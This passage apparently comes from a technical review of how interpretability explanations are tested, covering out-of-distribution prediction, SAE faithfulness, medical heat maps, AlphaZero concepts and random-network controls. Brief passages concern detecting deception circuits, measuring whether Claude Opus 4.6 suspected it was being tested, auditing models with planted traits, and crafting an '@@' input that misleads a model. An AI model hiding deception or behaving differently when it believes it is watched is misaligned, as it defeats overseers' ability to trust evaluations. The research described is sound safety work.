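Causal methods did much better in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which tested predictions of whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. The five tasks included judging whether a price falls within a range and working out which of two named people receives something. The researchers made the prompts unfamiliar in ten ways, such as changing the currency format, adding typos or using names from another language.

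Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, is a form of patching:

1. Using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, find the part of its activations that holds an important intermediate value, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and save that part of its activations.
3. Copy the saved part into runs on several familiar prompts.
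4. Check how often the output changes as the mechanism implies. The more often it does, the more likely the model is to have answered the unfamiliar prompt correctly.

The table compares this with two simpler methods: the probability the model gives to its answer and a probe on the prompt's last token. The scores work as before, so guessing would get 0.5.

| Prompts | Model's own probability | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
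|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The probe gave the best predictions of the three methods on familiar price questions, but it did badly when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt.

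The method works best when researchers understand the mechanism well. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions, it was no better than the model's own probabilities, probably because questions about law and algebra share little apart from their format. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of whether it was correct, perhaps because the model computes them easily even when it later makes a mistake.

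These results don't contradict the bracket study. Huang and colleagues studied one model and needed its activations on each unfamiliar prompt, whereas Li and colleagues compared many models and used only their activations on familiar strings. A bank could use counterfactual simulation to flag doubtful decisions as applications arrive from a new city. To forecast the model's behaviour before any applications arrive, the bank would need something more like the attention patterns.

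### Designing an input to mislead the model

An explanation can also predict which inputs will make a model fail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. According to their explanation, the model counts the characters since the last line break, compares this count with the line width to estimate the remaining space, and checks whether the next word fits. Replacing the part of the activations that holds the count changed where the model broke the line.

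Some of the attention heads involved attend from one line break back to the previous one. The researchers looked at other kinds of text and found that, in records of code changes, these heads attended to "@@", which marks a place where a line count might sensibly restart. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

The test prompt ended just before the word "aluminum", which was too long for the space left on the line. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" without changing the length of the line disrupted this prediction, and the heads attended to "@@" as expected.

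To check whether any meaningless insertion would have had this effect, Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs only moderately lowered the probability of a line break, which usually remained the most likely output. A few lowered it much more, and most of these looked like code or punctuation for separating text. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to have a larger effect.

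The prediction about "@@" passes Mayo's test well, because without the explanation there would be little reason to expect "@@" to be worse than most other pairs. The evidence about the other disruptive pairs is weaker, because the researchers found them by trying 180 pairs and then used the attention patterns to explain the results. The comparison used a single prompt, although "@@" also misled the model in a different task, choosing the shorter of two pieces of text.

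### Causal understanding or successful prediction

Li and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should treat predicting behaviour on unseen inputs as a goal in its own right. Engineers publish tolerances that tell users when an instrument may fail, and predictions from a model's internals could serve the same purpose. Geneticists have linked red hair to people's responses to painkillers using only correlations. Gene-editing experiments can be misleading because the editing itself can trigger other changes in a cell, and ablating part of a network might cause similar problems.

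This is an instrumentalist view of science, in which the purpose of a theory is to predict what people will observe. Realists want the things a theory describes to exist. To an instrumentalist, it doesn't matter that sign-matching heads suppress the nested rule, as long as they reliably indicate it.

The sign-matching pattern predicts that a model will follow the nested rule but does not produce this behaviour, so it does not explain why the model follows the rule. This matters to someone who wants to change the model. A developer who noticed that sign-matching heads accompany the nested rule might strengthen them to make a model follow the rule more closely, which would probably have the opposite effect.

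Correlations across models are also hard to obtain for the systems people most want to understand. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of tiny models to see which signs were reliable, but no company can train hundreds of versions of its largest model for this purpose. Correlations can also weaken when the training changes, as they did when the researchers held out a combination of settings.

Biderman and colleagues defend a position between these two. They say a theory that predicts nothing is hardly a theory, but they don't think prediction is enough for understanding, because someone could fit a curve to past training runs and extend it without knowing why it works. A causal test can expose such a predictor. Testing on unfamiliar inputs is also useful because it can reveal that a causal claim holds only for the prompts used to establish it.

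### Explanations tied to familiar inputs

Many explanations describe a simplified copy of a model, and the copy may stop matching the original when the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket. They then simplified the second layer's attention by keeping only its most important directions.

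With just four directions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often differed from it, so anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original. Another simplification, which made the model attend to a single bracket at a time, would have led them to overestimate the original, because it did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

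Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, found using text formatted as chat, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric reason in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. An SAE learns the directions that a model's activations mostly follow on the training text, but the activations may follow different directions on other text.

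In the simplest case, the familiar activations all lie along one line, the unfamiliar ones lie along another line 30 degrees away, and the SAE has learned only the first line. It can then capture at most cos²(30°), or 75%, of the squared size of the unfamiliar activations. For activations with many dimensions, Lim and colleagues define the faithfulness gap as

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_SAE‖

where Π_new is the projection onto the main directions of the unfamiliar activations and Π_SAE is the projection onto the main directions in the SAE's dictionary. They prove that the extra loss from using the SAE's directions lies between two fixed multiples of Δ². In the example with two lines, Δ² is 0.5 and the loss is half of that, or 25%.

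The remedy Lim and colleagues propose is to rotate the dictionary towards the new directions and then refit it. On tests of causal faithfulness, this did at least as well as retraining on the unfamiliar inputs. But it needs a sample of those inputs, so it can't help with unforeseen changes. The same features are active as before, but they now stand for different directions, so their old labels may be wrong.

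Some features transfer to kinds of input that were absent from the SAE's training data. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations from text alone, and found that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge. They chose this example partly because it was easy to interpret, so it doesn't show how often features transfer.

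Failures to transfer are especially worrying when researchers are looking for something dangerous. Barez and colleagues ask whether a model is safe if researchers find no circuit for deception in a more interpretable copy of it. The copy might produce the same outputs in a different way. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that the copy may also behave differently from the original in unfamiliar situations, where deception might first appear.

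In May 2026, Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One family was concept bottleneck models, which are designed to base their outputs on concepts that experts have specified.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
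| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the "no" for predictions from attention is hard to reconcile with the bracket models or the effect of "@@". That rating is fairer as a criticism of attention heat maps alone. Predicting how a model will label "())(" from a heat map requires a further hypothesis, such as Li and colleagues' proposal that attention to violations would indicate the nested rule.

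## What can expert judgement show?

Researchers can check a prediction by running the model, but they often show an explanation to a specialist and ask whether it looks right. Doctors review heat maps laid over X-rays, and the credit officer in the loan example reviewed an explanation and approved it. How useful these judgements are depends on what the specialist is an expert in.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the model

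An expert such as a radiologist, biologist or chess grandmaster can judge whether an explanation describes a good reason for a model's output, but not whether the model used that reason. For example, a radiologist can say whether a heat map highlights the collapsed part of a lung on an X-ray, and whether that area would give a doctor good grounds for the diagnosis. She has no special knowledge of which pixels affected the model's output.

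An interpretability researcher who has studied the model can tell whether an attribution method suits that kind of network and which controls are missing from an experiment. But the researcher can't tell from a heat map why the model produced its output, and may not notice when a highlighted area makes no medical sense.

The two kinds of expert can do more together. Suppose the heat map for a collapsed lung highlights a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researcher might see only a bright patch near the ribs, but the radiologist would recognise the drain and know that a model that relies on drains could miss untreated patients. The researcher could then erase the drain from the image and check whether the output changes. The radiologist supplies the hypothesis and explains why it matters, but the evidence about the model comes from erasing the drain.

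### Rating an explanation and using it

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** people do a real task with the explanations, such as diagnosing patients.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without specialist knowledge, do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output.
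- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and a formal measure, such as the number of rules in an explanation, stands in for its quality.

Experts can judge explanations directly or use them in a task, and the two kinds of study measure different things. A radiologist who chooses the better of two heat maps is testing face validity, which is whether an explanation looks right. If she makes diagnoses with and without heat maps, researchers can measure whether the maps help.

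In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated several ways of explaining software that recognises anatomy, and gave heat maps the lowest average score. One surgeon complained that the heat map concentrated on the most obvious boundaries and neglected the areas next to them, where surgery is most dangerous. This criticism required surgical knowledge, but the heat map may still have been faithful, because the software may rely on the obvious boundaries.

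*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a test of whether heat maps help radiologists. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Some of this improvement may have come from seeing each image a second time. The researchers could have checked for this by showing half of the images with heat maps first.

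Even a real improvement would not show that the heat maps were faithful, because a map that marks tumours accurately will help a radiologist whether or not the model used those pixels.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Researchers can also have radiologists mark the disease themselves, then measure how closely the heat maps match their marks. The radiologists never see the heat maps, so a persuasive one can't influence them.

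*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared the output of seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts match one another.

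The researchers used two measures. Overlap is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, which is the Jaccard index applied to pixels. Hit rate is how often the hottest point on the heat map falls inside the reference outline. For the second group of radiologists, they replaced the hottest point with the point each radiologist thought most representative of the finding. The two measures can give very different results. One heat map for fluid around the lungs had an overlap of only 0.078, but its hottest point fell inside the reference outline.

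Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from gradients in a late layer of the network, was generally the best method. On X-rays where the model had correctly detected the finding, Grad-CAM's overlap was on average about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was on average 29% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

The radiologists' outlines are an imprecise standard. Their highest average overlap with the reference was 0.72, for enlarged hearts, and Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than theirs on two of the ten findings.

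In a second study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and pneumonia. To help interpret such scores, they also averaged the reference markings from other X-rays into a single map and used it for every patient. The scores below combine precision and recall over pixels, and a perfect map would score 1.

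| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Average of markings on other X-rays | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Only XRAI scored significantly better than the average map on either disease, even though the average map contains no information about the patient or the model. A heat map can therefore match experts' markings fairly well just by highlighting the places where a disease usually appears.

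XRAI also failed a test of whether its maps depended on what the model had learned. Arun and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until no trained weights remained. XRAI's maps for the fully randomized model still resembled its original maps more than its maps of two different X-rays typically resembled each other. If the researchers had judged the methods only by how well they matched the markings, they would have chosen a method that was too insensitive to the model it was supposed to explain.

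Heat maps still locate findings on chest X-rays much less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports hit rates for 520 findings. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121, one of the networks Saporta and colleagues had used, and 38.1% of the time for a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. Radiologists had a hit rate of 88.8%. Grad-CAM did much better on enlarged hearts, with a hit rate of 96.4% for DenseNet-121 at one hospital. But the heart is in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a map that was identical for every patient could also do well.

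Some developers object to using overlap for this comparison. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, argues that a model can attend to the right region without tracing the exact edge of the disease. This is a reasonable criticism of overlap, but it doesn't explain the gap in hit rates, which don't depend on tracing edges. The report also describes chest X-rays on which the model attended to the right region and still gave the wrong answer, so an accurate account of where a model looked leaves out how the model used the information.

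### A faulty model or a faulty heat map

When a heat map misses the disease, either the model or the heat map may be wrong, as with the heat map that highlighted a branch instead of a bird. Saporta and colleagues point out that both may be wrong.

If the model is detecting chest drains, a heat map that highlights the drain gives the hospital what it wants. If the model is using the lung and the heat map is wrong, the hospital might reject a good model. The radiologist sees a highlighted drain in both cases, so the hospital can't use her markings to distinguish them.

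A heat map that matches the expert's markings is ambiguous too. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a sensible-looking map can come from a flawed model combined with an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the model relies on drains, but the attribution method tends to highlight lungs whatever the model does. The radiologist would approve the heat map, and the hospital would keep using a model that misses untreated patients.

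Saporta and colleagues found that their model was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes. It would rank a random X-ray with a device above a random one without a device about 97% of the time. But the hottest point on the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

The researchers suspect that the heat maps do badly partly because they are coarse. Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 squares, stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each square is more than 140 pixels across. The model might also be recognising signs of serious illness, since very ill patients are more likely to have tubes. Erasing the devices from the images would test this better than comparing the heat maps with more radiologists' outlines, which would not settle the question.

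The 2026 study got more information from the same markings by comparing hit rates for detected findings with those for all findings. If a model detects a disease from its visible signs, its heat maps should hit the disease more often when the model has detected it. For DenseNet-121 they did, with a hit rate of 69% for detected findings and 54% for all findings. For the vision transformer, the hit rate was lower for detected findings (15%) than for all findings (37%). The transformer may have been relying on something other than the visible disease, or Grad-CAM may work poorly on transformers.

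### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Expert judgement is an especially poor standard for checking explanations when the model is better at the task than the experts are. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether grandmasters could learn from explanations of its play, rather than asking them to judge the explanations.

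AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with its activations along worse ones. They looked for a direction v in the activations, using as few neurons as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activation on the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the activation on a worse one. The direction then represents something that the preferred continuation has at least as much of, such as active pieces. To find things that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.

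They called each direction a concept and kept only those that passed two tests. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that positions illustrating it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose the same moves as the final version. It also had to be new, which they judged by whether activations from AlphaZero's games could represent it better than activations from human games. More than 97% of the concepts failed the teachability test.

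Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment with three stages:

1. They chose moves in positions that illustrated three or four concepts, usually with four positions for each concept.
2. They studied the same positions along with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

The researchers randomly chose the positions for the first and third stages, and never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

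| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but the usual formula applied to the published counts gives at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

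The larger problem is the lack of a control group. The grandmasters may have improved because they learned the concepts, or because studying AlphaZero's moves taught them to expect counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's continuations in randomly chosen positions. The researchers made this comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions that illustrated a concept.

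The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players in the third stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

A controlled experiment with many more players could show that the concepts are useful to people, but not that AlphaZero uses them to choose its moves. The 2023 version includes a causal test of whether AlphaZero uses chess themes that people had already labelled. Strengthening the direction for a theme made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. This suggests that the method can find directions AlphaZero uses, but the grandmasters' results don't provide similar evidence for the new concepts.

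### Biases in expert ratings

The grandmasters' comments would have been a much less reliable test than their moves. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the position around Black's king. After seeing AlphaZero's continuation, the grandmaster called its move "clever". The comment may be right, but people see the merits of an answer more easily after being shown it. A specialist who sees a model's output and an explanation together can similarly find reasons why the explanation must be correct. Researchers can limit this hindsight by asking specialists to write down what they expect before showing them the explanation.

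Experts may also prefer explanations that look plausible. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists gave high ratings to guided backpropagation, a gradient method. In their own pneumonia tests, the method's heat maps located the disease no better for a trained model than for a model with random weights.

Decoy explanations can reveal this bias. Researchers could mix genuine heat maps with maps from an untrained model or from another patient's X-ray. Suppose radiologists accept 90% of the genuine maps and 85% of the decoys. Their approval of the genuine maps would then be weak evidence, because they accept decoys almost as often. The decoys have to look as polished as the genuine maps, because otherwise the radiologists could reject them on appearance alone.

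The choice of examples also affects what expert judgement can show. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from a model that classifies chest X-rays. They gave the maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, and judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected area. But all 100 maps came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the scores don't measure the plausibility of its heat maps when it makes a mistake, which is when a doctor would most need a warning.

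Random sampling avoids this problem. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 50 randomly selected heat maps from each of three sets of scans. The radiologist judged that only 37 of the 150 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the right slice of the scan, and that none pointed to the core of the disease. The task was harder than the one in *PulmoX-Net* and the models were different, so the selection of examples explains at most part of the difference in results.

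That evaluation was also blinded. In a blinded evaluation, raters don't know details that could sway them, such as which method produced each explanation. Blinding matters most when the raters developed the method, because developers are prone to confirmation bias, as Dembinsky and colleagues warn. They also report that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with the rater's cultural background, so a panel of similar experts may agree more than experts in general would.

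### Agreement between raters

Researchers often use several raters and report how often they agree. This figure can be high even if the raters have little ability to tell good explanations from bad ones. Suppose two radiologists each judge whether 100 heat maps are right:

| | Second radiologist: right | Second radiologist: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist: right | 80 | 8 |
| First radiologist: wrong | 8 | 4 |

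They agree on 84 maps. But each calls 88% of the maps "right", so they would often agree by chance. If their judgements were unrelated, both would say "right" 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the time and both would say "wrong" 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of the time, giving 78.9% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These radiologists agree on 84% of the maps but achieve only about a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance.

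A low kappa means that at least one rater is unreliable or that the raters understood the question differently. A high kappa shows that they apply similar standards, but the standards may be wrong. If two radiologists assume that the model must be using the lung, both will approve every heat map that highlights the lung and reject every one that highlights a drain.

### Language models as graders

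Researchers increasingly use language models to do this marking, because thousands of explanations are too many to mark by hand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to decide whether descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) showed that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand, and the model agreed with them on 97%.

How much that 97% means depends on how many of the descriptions referred to a test. If half of them did, 97% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.94. If only six did, a grader that always answered "no" would agree with the researchers on 180 of the 186, which is also 97%, but its kappa would be 0. The figure also doesn't show how often the grader wrongly answered "yes", and a single wrong "yes" was enough to count a whole transcript as aware.

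The researchers counted a description as a sign of awareness if it named a familiar benchmark. A grader could apply this rule perfectly even if naming a benchmark were not a sign of awareness. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find, so outside graders who didn't know the hypothesis would have provided a stronger check.

The researchers and the grader were judging what the descriptions meant, and none of them could observe whether Claude suspected a test. Even 100% agreement would therefore show only that the grader reads the descriptions as the researchers do, not that the descriptions are true of the model.

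Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another grader to mark reports from AI agents that had investigated a model with a planted trait. Two researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They then used the grader on all the reports without changing the instructions again, which prevented adjustments to suit the results. But the match on those 22 reports isn't evidence that the grader was accurate, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions to produce it. Even if the grader had matched their verdicts on 22 new reports, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 13%.

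The researchers had also changed the grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because an earlier grader had undervalued it. The change may well have been fair, but it could favour agents that used an NLA, the tool under test. The researchers could check for this by having people grade a random sample of the reports without knowing which tools each agent was given.

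## How well do the checks work when the right answer is known?

The loan analyst's error rates were hypothetical, because researchers can measure such rates only where they already know which explanations are true. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so running a check on it shows how easily the check passes an explanation of something that isn't there. Researchers can also plant a known answer in a model and measure how often the check accepts it.

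### Heat maps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the kind of random-weight test that XRAI failed on chest X-rays. They tested several attribution methods by randomizing a network's weights, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. A heat map that depends on what the network has learned should change when the weights are randomized.

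Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about what a handwritten zero looks like, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the zero as evidence for the network's answer.

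Some results depended on how the researchers measured similarity. With integrated gradients, the sizes of the pixel scores still correlated with the original map after the researchers had randomized several layers, because the method multiplies by the input, which keeps the object's outline visible. When they included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

Two methods that both trace edges would agree closely about any model. A good control for this compares one method's explanation of the trained network with the other method's explanation of a random network, using the same image. If these overlap nearly as much as when both methods explain the trained network, the methods' agreement has little to do with the model. Checking whether both methods agree about the random network isn't enough, because two good methods should agree there too. A random network's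 output depends on its input in a definite way, which both would describe correctly.

Failing the random-weight test doesn't prove that a method ignores the model, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. In a picture of one object, almost any sensible map will highlight that object. So the study used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did. It highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps for a random network looked different.

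### Accurate descriptions of random networks

Descriptions of SAE features can also score well on held-out text when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and SAEs trained on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and then judged whether each feature would fire on marked words.

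In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The researchers also ran the trained model on noise, so that the same word started as a different list of numbers each time it appeared. Scores then fell close to chance, which shows that bad descriptions can fail the test.

The descriptions of the random models may well have been correct. Random weights still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE could learn a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and the description "fires on 'Tuesday'" would predict its activity on new text. The researchers found that features in random models tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range. A high score is therefore good evidence about when a feature fires, but poor evidence that the model learned the concept in training.

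Trained and random models are sometimes easier to tell apart. The gap in scores was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers found a clear difference. Recurrence across seeds may be a better check than description scores, since it distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis but deliberately left out the usual correction for testing many places at once, and found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

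*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a routine safeguard against similar results in interpretability. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network, repeats it on many randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If seven of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

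The researchers tried this on probes for BERT, an older language model. They first tested probes that judged whether film reviews were positive, scoring them on held-out reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT easily beat guessing. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 random networks, although the later layers came closer to a detectable difference. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn in training that "dreadful" suggests a negative review.

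Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. The comparison measures what BERT's training added, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. Much of this information is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the start, and it survives a pass through random layers.

The choice of what to randomise therefore matters. In a third experiment, probes predicted where places are on a map from their names. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than those on the random layers, so the trained layers had added information about location to what the embeddings already contained.

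An explanation can beat random networks and still be wrong. In a small example from the paper, a model copies its input, 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part holds a 1. If B is set to 0, A alone still gives the right output, and if A is set to 0, B alone does. A researcher who judges circuits this way would therefore accept A, B, or both together, and any of the three would outperform a random network. Forcing only A to 0 when the input is 1 rules out the circuit made up of A alone, because that circuit predicts 0 while the real model still outputs 1. The equivalent test on B rules out the circuit made up of B alone.

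The paper argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as controls for probes that memorise, are statistical controls under another name. This is its response to the objection that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

### Recovering known features

A random network can expose false positives, but it has no right answer to find. To test methods against a known answer, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They tested four types of SAE and gave each one the correct number of features and the number that should be active.

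When all the features were equally common, three of the four types captured about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features (one found three out of 3,200). The fourth type found 99.9% of the features. The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real models. All four types captured about 71% of the variation, but the best found only 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

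SAEs did much better in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial example, recovering 80 of 100 features almost perfectly. But that example had about three features per dimension, while this one had 32. Nobody knows which example is closer to a real language model, or whether real activations are sums of separate features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown. They trained some SAEs normally and others with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values. If the usual scores reflect what an SAE has learned, the restricted SAEs should score much worse.

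| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation captured | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most surprising, because it comes from a causal test. However, one kind of restricted SAE still had plenty of room to learn, because its feature directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity close to 0, but a direction allowed to move this far can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. The other two kinds, which held either the encoder or the decoder directions fixed, are stricter controls.

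### Transformers with a known algorithm

Researchers can also write an algorithm directly into a transformer's weights. Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the test environments Tracr, InterpBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark make it easier to check whether a method recovers a known mechanism.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used hard-coded transformers to test a way of telling whether two models use the same algorithm. The models had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list first, and the other two looked for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 models for each algorithm, with different designs and weights, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

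The measure compares how close a model's activations are to those of its own variants and to those of the other model. If each is closer about half the time, the two models are indistinguishable and the score is 1. If the model's own variants are always closer, the score is 0. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with counting algorithms.

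All 100 variants of an algorithm came from a single original, so the measure might be detecting that shared origin. The sorting results are evidence against this. Different sorting algorithms came from separate originals, yet they must have averaged at least 0.24, even if the 0.43 includes each algorithm's comparison with itself.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on working out which of two named people receives something. Earlier circuit research had found that the two families do this differently. Models from the same family scored 0.73 or 0.92 on average, depending on the family, and models from different families scored 0.13. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because the "right answer" comes from other interpretability research.

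### When ties look like agreement

Sheng and Fu's own experiment shows how a comparison can go wrong even in a controlled setting. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They generated the proofs from fixed rules and knew which complex proofs combined which simple ones. But they had not built a known answer into the models, so they did not know how the trained models applied the rules.

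One study compared an ordinary model with one whose training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. The study listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit. For proofs that both models got right, the two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666, which looks like strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

However, many of the heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. Two lists of top heads could therefore overlap just because both took the same tied heads first. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, with no change to the models, circuits or scores.

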